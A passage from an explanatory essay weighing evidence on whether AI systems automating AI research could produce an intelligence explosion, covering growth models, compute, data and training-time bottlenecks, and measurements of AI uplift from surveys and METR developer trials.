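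The result changes if λ is lower, even with r still at 1.39 and the first doubling still at 4.5 months. With λ at 1, the highest value that Jones's equation normally allows, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months and requires a nearly 4,000-fold gain in efficiency. With λ at 0.6, it takes a little over three years and requires an almost million-fold gain. All three versions count as an explosion in the equation, but the last requires such a large gain that software might reach its limits first. The year-and-a-half figure is therefore better read as one illustration than as a central forecast.

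The calculation is cautious in that it starts at today's pace, although full automation would suddenly add millions of AI researchers to a workforce of thousands. According to Jones's equation with λ = 0.6, multiplying labour by a thousand would immediately make progress 63 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill think such results show that people are using the equation far outside the conditions it was made for. Jones was describing economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. His equation has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so an unlimited number of researchers would produce unlimited progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which a sudden increase in researchers brings only a limited gain at any given level of software, but it is harder to estimate from the available data.

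Ho and Whitfill conclude that new experiments would now be more useful than further modelling. They suggest, for example, finding out how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it comes from data, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might also learn to improve the data by filtering it or generating new problems.

### Growth without an asymptote

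In the power-law version of the equation, growth that keeps accelerating beyond an exponential always ends in a vertical asymptote, a date at which efficiency becomes infinite. Ord shows that this is a consequence of raising A to a fixed power, which is convenient but not the only possibility. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The growth rate is then log(A), which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. Yet A is finite at every date, because it grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. To check whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite, one can add up the time that each small increase in A takes, all the way to infinity. The curve has an asymptote if the total is finite.

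Such an equation could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003 and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of equations gives this kind of growth, and a little duplicated effort would put AI research outside that range. Ord considers it a minor case until the calculation includes the time that each turn of the feedback loop takes.

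### Generation time

In Jones's equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but in a real company an improvement helps only once a system that contains it is in use. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. This time varies greatly between loops. A new technology for making chips can take decades, a better pretraining method takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds.

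Suppose, for example, that A starts at 1 and gains A² per generation, a far stronger feedback than any of the estimates of r imply. If improvements take effect continuously, A becomes infinite by the end of the first generation. If they take effect only at the end of each generation, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which takes two and a half years if a generation lasts six months. A grows extremely fast in this second case, but it remains finite after every generation.

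A fixed generation time rules out an asymptote however large the gains are, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit. Ord proves that once infinitely many generations do fit, A only needs to grow without bound for there to be an asymptote, and even a small and shrinking gain from each generation can be enough.

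Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each generation brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6, the tenth doubling takes less than two months. With six months between systems, the company could keep up that pace only if each new system were more than eight times as efficient as the one before.

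Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that already run in seconds improve only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher, and they probably run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. If generation times can't approach zero, explosive growth usually outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, which is an unusual case in the continuous equation.

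In one plausible scenario, human research first improves AI at a roughly exponential rate. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as the software approaches some limit. As an invented example, suppose each generation doubles efficiency. Cutting the generation time from a year to a month would raise the yearly gain from 2-fold to about 4,000-fold. If a month were the minimum, growth would then stop accelerating.

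Ruling out an asymptote therefore gives little reassurance about the speed of change. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. But the argument does weaken any forecast of a precise singularity date based on extrapolating a curve. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10, 20 and then 30 percent over three successive months. Someone using the power-law equation might infer that an asymptote was coming. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be finite at every date.

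No finite stretch of data can prove that an asymptote lies ahead or rule one out, because slow growth can speed up later. Ord thinks a measured r above 1 is still evidence of an explosion, but only limited evidence. It would also help to know how short generations have become and how much shorter they could get. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

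### More copies or better minds

The equation describes machines that become more efficient to run, whereas Good imagined machines that become more intelligent. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and says we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

This omission could make the equation too pessimistic or too optimistic. AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent as well as cheaper, and would presumably do whichever helped more, so Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound. But copies are only useful if they can do the work. Ho and Whitfill say that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord adds that even with unlimited computation, present methods might not produce a system that does well at tasks whose results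 nobody can score cleanly.

Replacing efficiency with intelligence in the equation would require a scale for intelligence, and there isn't an agreed one. The choice of scale can change the shape of growth, including whether it is faster than exponential. For example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured by Elo ratings, the standard scale for chess players. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds. Whether growth has an asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

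Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. A system that never made a mistake on METR's kinds of tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but might still learn slowly or lack original ideas.

### Efficiency and capability as two conditions

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, tries to correct the assumption in Jones's equation that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only humans can do.

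In this model, software progress raises both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work a given number of chips produces on those tasks. If an AI writes better code at the same cost, that counts as efficiency, even though most people would call it a gain in capability. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

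Rising efficiency alone eventually achieves little, because the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. The size of this effect depends on how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With the value that Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour raises total research to only about six times what the humans could do alone if they have to do half of the tasks, or about 370 times if they have to do a tenth. Rising capability alone is not enough either, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks with no additional AI researchers to do the work.

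An explosion therefore has two conditions. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. Each condition has its own version of r, and if either r is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls, however high the other is.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

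The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and who can do them. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Using the distribution of human working time across tasks of different lengths in METR's collection, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Only 46 percent of the growth in horizons counts as software progress, since part of it comes from extra chips. The capability return is then estimated at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

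This second figure rests on little data, because the estimate of 60 percent depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects last for months. METR's tasks are also tidier than everyday research. This is a smaller problem because Tadepalli uses only the growth rate of the horizon, which would be the same if horizons on real work were shorter by a constant factor. The rate would be too high if the gap between tests and real work were widening.

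Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges each time. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the runs and the capability condition in 85 percent, but both held in only 49 percent. A forecaster who checked just one condition would therefore overestimate the chance of an explosion. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the runs. If AI keeps learning to do longer tasks but the cost of running it doesn't fall fast enough, the loop fades.

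The rate of efficiency progress is also the input on which the sources disagree most. Tadepalli combines four estimates. One is about 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling prices of openly available models after subtracting hardware improvements. Another is about 9 percent a year, and counts only the algorithmic improvements that help equally at every scale of training. Used alone, the first would put the efficiency return at 1.36 and the second would put it at 0.1. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate from prices, which is closest to what the model requires, and a sixth to each of the others. That is a reasonable compromise, but an average of such different numbers can't settle whether the true return is above or below 1. An explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

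Tadepalli's model leaves out some ways an explosion could happen. Humans always keep some share of the tasks in the model, so it can't describe a company that has automated all of its research, which is where Eth and Davidson's analysis begins. It treats an AI with better research taste than any human as only more efficient, although such an AI might find approaches that no number of ordinary researchers would. The model also leaves out generation time and researchers' need for chips to run experiments, and Tadepalli considers that need for chips one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

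## What could hold the feedback back: compute, data, human-only tasks and training time

Calculations with r treat research labour as the only thing an AI company has to increase. The company also needs chips for experiments, data for training, people for the work AI can't do, and time for training runs to finish. A shortage of any of these could slow the feedback even if r is well above 1. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham considered most of these obstacles in a research note for METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

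### Researchers without chips

Researchers usually test an idea by training one model with it and one without it, which ties up chips. If a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher has a thousandth of the chips. How much this slows research depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. A careful researcher can drop weak ideas before testing them, design smaller experiments and learn more from each result.

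Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily a company that keeps its costs down replaces one input with another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of chips, the company uses about 2 percent more chips per researcher. The usual formula for the resulting research effort is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

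K is the number of chips for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of chips. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Suppose chips and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, so that research effort also starts at 1. It then changes as follows:

| σ | Ten times the researchers, same chips | A thousand times the researchers, same chips | Same researchers, no chips |
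|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 0.25 |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many researchers the company adds. This ceiling depends on the weight of chips, and would be tenfold instead of twofold if that weight were a tenth. So a σ below 1 allows a burst of faster progress, but the burst can't sustain itself for long.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the condition for an explosion in each case, with a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as in Jones's equation. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the effort grows, so (1−γ) × λ must exceed β. The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 then accelerates only if chips have a weight below one third. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. If they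 did, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, chip prices from rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI. Whitfill and Wu compared the companies' mix of chips and staff with the relative prices of the two.

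They estimated σ in two ways. When they counted raw computation as the input alongside labour, σ was 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace chips. When they instead counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

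The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, and the two versions interpret this differently. One looks at the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. For compute's share of spending to rise anyway, the companies must have been buying much more of it in place of other things. The other looks at the price of an experiment of nearly full size, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. The companies spent a larger share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, so they probably can't do without them. Which interpretation is right depends on whether a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest models.

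Forecasts shouldn't rely much on either figure. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the version that is supposed to measure its effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. If the one-third figure were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would cancel out, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both results. The raw-compute version has better data, but its estimate changed completely when Whitfill and Wu controlled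 for the size of training runs, which shouldn't have affected it.

### Whether useful experiments have to grow

Some evidence suggests that researchers can develop ideas well below full scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among those that needed significant compute, the amount doubled every year. Compute for training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so compute for developing these improvements seems to have grown more slowly. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. However, the catalogue covers only methods that companies disclosed, and they may not disclose the ones that took the most compute to develop.

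Small experiments can also mislead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that in a tiny training run of about 10^15 operations, the LSTM, an older network design, needed about 6 times as much computation as the transformer that replaced it to get the same result. At 10^17 operations it needed 28 times as much, and extrapolating to the scale of the first transformers gives about 91 times. A researcher who tested only at the smallest scale would have badly underestimated the transformer, but tests at several small scales could have shown its advantage growing and allowed a projection to larger ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already make such projections from very small models, and that AI researchers might learn to make better ones. In Whitfill and Wu's framework, better projections would be a way around the compute shortage, because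 the same chips could do the work of more full-size experiments.

DeepSeek-V3 offers evidence for both sides of the argument about compute. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Better algorithms made up much of the difference, but Epoch AI notes that the most important of them work best at large scale.

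Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent improvements inflate estimates of r from years of rapid chip growth, but expects the error to be small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This is plausible, but only the companies can confirm it. The published estimates of r mostly come from outsiders who compare models years apart.

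In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This supports the near view, because Anthropic advanced the frontier without relying mainly on ever larger training runs. McCandlish also said that outside estimates of training compute are often too high, which casts some doubt on the estimates Whitfill and Wu had to use for earlier years.

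But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if most of the chips are used to find better algorithms rather than for the final training run. Algorithmic progress can still depend heavily on chips, so we can't infer from Kaplan's statement what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing.

Companies could use the same chips to run experiments or to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently thought that more AI labour was worth some lost experiments, though the share may have started tiny. If compute becomes the main limit on progress, companies should stop moving chips from experiments to AI labour, because extra AI researchers would add to the ideas waiting to be tested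 without speeding up progress.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest more direct tests. A company could give randomly chosen teams more AI labour, more chips for experiments, or both, and compare their progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Regular figures on how companies divide their chips would also help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap on the compute AI companies use to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate is rough, but even these forecasters, who expect an explosion, assume that chips affect its date.

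### Text, synthetic data and checkable feedback

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can also write worked examples for a model to copy, but they may struggle once the model is better than they are.

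Better algorithms relieve the shortage of text only if they let a model learn more from each token. An algorithm that only uses less compute per token reduces the need for chips, but the company still runs out of text. Cunningham and colleagues cite research arguing that most past algorithmic progress has made better use of data. If that is right, the supply of text matters less than the projection suggests. They also found almost no figures on what AI companies spend on data, so it is hard to tell how scarce good data already is.

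Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids much of the data shortage, because the models produce their own training data. How much they can produce depends on the supply of problems and chips rather than on how much people have written. AI research suits this method better than most work does, except for questions about full-size models. One measurement there may require an entire training run, so a lack of chips limits the data.

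A shortage of text should show up in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their loss over time, and both are still falling. 机器之心 reports a large drop for a model that Anthropic had in November 2026 but hadn't released. A company can also lower its loss with more chips or better-chosen text, so these curves don't show how much useful text is left, but they do show that any shortage hadn't stopped progress by late 2026. If the curves flatten while models keep improving at mathematics and code, text has probably become a limit, and progress will depend on how much work a program can check.

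### The work that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over 80 days of the work. People still need 20 days to choose the question, decide whether a surprising result is real and approve the use of chips. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it can't be more than five times as fast. The slowest step limits the speed of the whole project, because speeding up the other steps makes it a larger share of the remaining time.

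The same thing can happen within the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half the compute, a tenfold reduction in one cuts the total by 45 percent, and even eliminating its compute use would only halve the total. Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might therefore speed up progress for a while on work that is easy to test, such as reducing the cost of running models, and then stall on network design.

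The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who took part in the shadow evaluations, expects people to have a lasting role. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. They keep the work between tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users get much better software.

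The precedent is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump when AI can do every well-defined task. It is weaker evidence about the years after that, because the boundary between well-defined work and the rest keeps moving. In the 100-day example, progress can be at most five times as fast as before if people still have 20 days of work, ten times if they have 10, and twenty times if they have 5. If the human part halves every year, the limit doubles every year, so progress can keep accelerating even though people are always the slowest step.

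*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of several kinds of research. Two kinds of feedback in the model work against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Advances in one field help research in others, as when better software helps design better chips, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are stronger than diminishing returns. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

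In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that all software research is automated but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors are. The simulation reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense within six years. That is much slower than Chan and colleagues' illustration, in which the pace of progress rises tenfold in a year and a half. It also isn't a software-driven explosion, because hardware and the wider economy contribute. The result depends on the speed of automation, which the simulation assumes. Chan and colleagues say that we lack data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they would slow progress.

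The wider loops matter because they could eventually remove the shortage of chips. In 2025 the research organization Forethought estimated a chance of about 50 percent that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration. It gave about 65 percent for feedback through better chip technology and 80 percent for feedback through producing more chips. If these subjective estimates are roughly right, a software-driven explosion that runs short of chips would be more likely to continue as a slower acceleration, limited by the pace of factory construction, than to end for good.

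If human-only tasks are the main constraint, AI labour will become cheaper and more plentiful, but the pace of improvement will still depend on the number of people. Unreviewed results would pile up, and staff would spend more of their time on the same few decisions. Cunningham and colleagues recommend interviewing research staff. Such interviews could identify those decisions before their effects show up in overall figures.

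### Waiting for training runs

A large training run can take three months or more. If each model must be finished before it can help design the next, a company gets at most four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast. If every generation doubled software efficiency, the gain would be sixteenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold from better algorithms in recent years. But Ord's analysis of generation time implies that progress couldn't keep accelerating unless generations became shorter or each one brought a larger gain than the last.

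Better methods can shorten a training run. If a new method needs a quarter of the computation, a company can match its last model in about three weeks instead of three months. It can also train for the full three months and get a much better model. A shorter run gives up some of that improvement, so a company that wants the best possible system has a reason to keep its runs long.

The other way around the delay is to keep the same pretrained model and improve it repeatedly through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and better tools. Each round takes less time than training a new model from scratch, and the improved model can help with the next round. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. The pretrained model may lack knowledge or abilities that post-training can't easily add, and reinforcement learning on long tasks has its own delays because the model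 must carry out the tasks before it can learn from them.

Companies also start new training runs before earlier ones finish. Anthropic's published curves include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, much less than three months apart. Overlapping runs give a company new models more often, but they don't shorten the feedback loop by the same amount. If each of those models took three months to train, the September model was well into its training before the August model could contribute.

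Adding researchers can't remove this delay if the work has to happen in a fixed order. Epoch AI has argued that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a singularity. To tell whether training time is the constraint, we would need to know how long each run takes and how much of a new model's improvement came from pretraining. If each round of post-training on the same model adds less than the one before, and progress jumps only when a new pretrained model arrives, then the length of pretraining limits how fast models can improve.

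### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam combined many of these objections in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, but argues that current evidence doesn't point to a sudden explosion. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

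Naam accepts that narrow superintelligence already exists, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks. This may weaken his case more than it seems to, because the feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues make this point, which is in line with Chalmers's restatement of the argument.

Naam's next objection is that real AI research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest. Good evidence supports this, including his own comparison of METR-style horizons with figures from inside the companies. But if the gap between benchmarks and real research stays the same size, it only delays automation. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings of the time horizon, or a year and a half at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The gap would have to keep widening to rule out an explosion rather than postpone it.

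Naam also argues that AI use brings sharply diminishing returns, so a large increase in AI output produces a much smaller increase in progress. The 100-day project shows why this happens and why it may not last. If AI takes over 50 days of the work, the project can become at most twice as fast. If it takes over another 45, the limit rises to twenty times. Both views predict small gains at an early stage, so we can't use them to judge which is right.

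The essay's claim that there is no visible acceleration has held up less well. It appeared almost two months before Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November report, which had much longer time horizons and a doubling time about half the original one. That doesn't refute Naam, because the trend changed too early for AI's own research to be the main cause. Chan and colleagues date the faster trend to 2024, and at the start of 2025 AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code.

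Naam argues that keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. The history supports him. The usual reply is that an automated workforce would grow too. That works for labour if r is above 1, but not for chips, which software can't produce. So this part of his case is only as strong as the evidence that research needs ever more compute. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. If he is right, λ is low, and a workforce of millions would speed up research far less than in proportion to its size.

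The claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak is the most important one and the easiest to question. Naam illustrates it with a chart that refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but they estimate that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises an AI model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive, research effort also roughly doubles, and the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on what engineers report about their own productivity, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

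The 15 percent threshold is itself uncertain because it assumes that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year when gains from everything after pretraining are included. If effort still grew threefold, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But effort has probably grown faster too, because companies now use so much more compute for AI labour, and this raises the threshold again. Engineers may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The available data are consistent with Naam's conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but they don't justify his confidence about the size of the gap.

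Naam reads OpenAI's data as further evidence of a weak loop. Such data describe the systems in use when a company collected them, while a forecast depends on how the strength of the loop changes. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam lists developments that could speed things up, admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data. The METR note and Chan and colleagues, whom he argues against, also call for AI companies to publish more about how AI contributes to their research.

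## How to measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on engineers' reports of their own productivity to calculate how strong the feedback loop is. Better evidence exists, but it is easy to misread. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human work, can refer to coding, to research labour as a whole, or to the overall pace of AI progress, and the three can differ widely at the same company. Most figures that AI companies publish are for coding, which is the easiest of the three to measure and the least useful for forecasting.

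### Code and unsupervised work

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

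The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure. It can rise because engineers have stopped typing code themselves, or because they now ask for many small programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Because these extra programs raise the share, Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

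A more useful measure is the share of work AI does with little supervision, since the remaining human work limits the overall speed. At Anthropic, this share reportedly rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But it doesn't reflect how valuable the tasks are, and AI probably takes over the routine ones first. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that AI also changes what work a company does. If the staff keep doing the same 100 tasks and AI does 35 small extra ones by itself, AI's share is 26 percent, even though the staff have just as much work to do.

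Anthropic also tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. These scores don't show how much work the researchers have actually handed over to the models.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for research labour. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it took half of the working time before AI, and that research output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. In the simplest economic model, eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else gives

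uplift to research labour = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the other work. It is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute (an elasticity σ of 0.5) and 2.91 if it is a good one (σ of 2). In the first case, researchers have little use for extra code and spend more of their time on other work. They spend only 17 percent of their time coding, so they must write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. In the second case, they spend 83 percent of their time coding and need to be only about five times as fast.

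Kwa then accounts for AI probably speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a factor of 1.83 reduces an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold increase, and the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also produce code that barely matters, like a web page for viewing a project's dependencies, or write more code because it has become fun.

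Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks this estimate puts too much weight on one number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which means an uplift of only 1.6 under the square-root rule.

Research progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Multiplying research labour by 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). So eight times as much code would not quite double the pace of research, even if every line were as good as before. This calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or interpreting results, which would raise the figure.

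### What people report about themselves

Surveys cover all of people's work, but people are poor judges of how they would have managed without AI. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add almost nothing to the project.

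The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. In one of these questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to a question about different dates were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged themselves in METR's earlier research. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

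Anthropic's surveys have had similar problems. METR reviewed the one in the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a March survey, the median employee reported a fourfold gain in output. By October, staff voting with emoji in Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the threefold rise would still be evidence of a real increase. But the polls were informal and may have used a different question, so even the trend is doubtful.

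### METR's trials with developers

A controlled trial can measure how AI affects people's speed without relying on their beliefs about it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks on their own projects, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

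The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, though it remains the best reason to distrust self-reports. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. When METR published the data in February 2026, the estimates had changed direction:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
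| Original trial, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell exactly how long a single task took.

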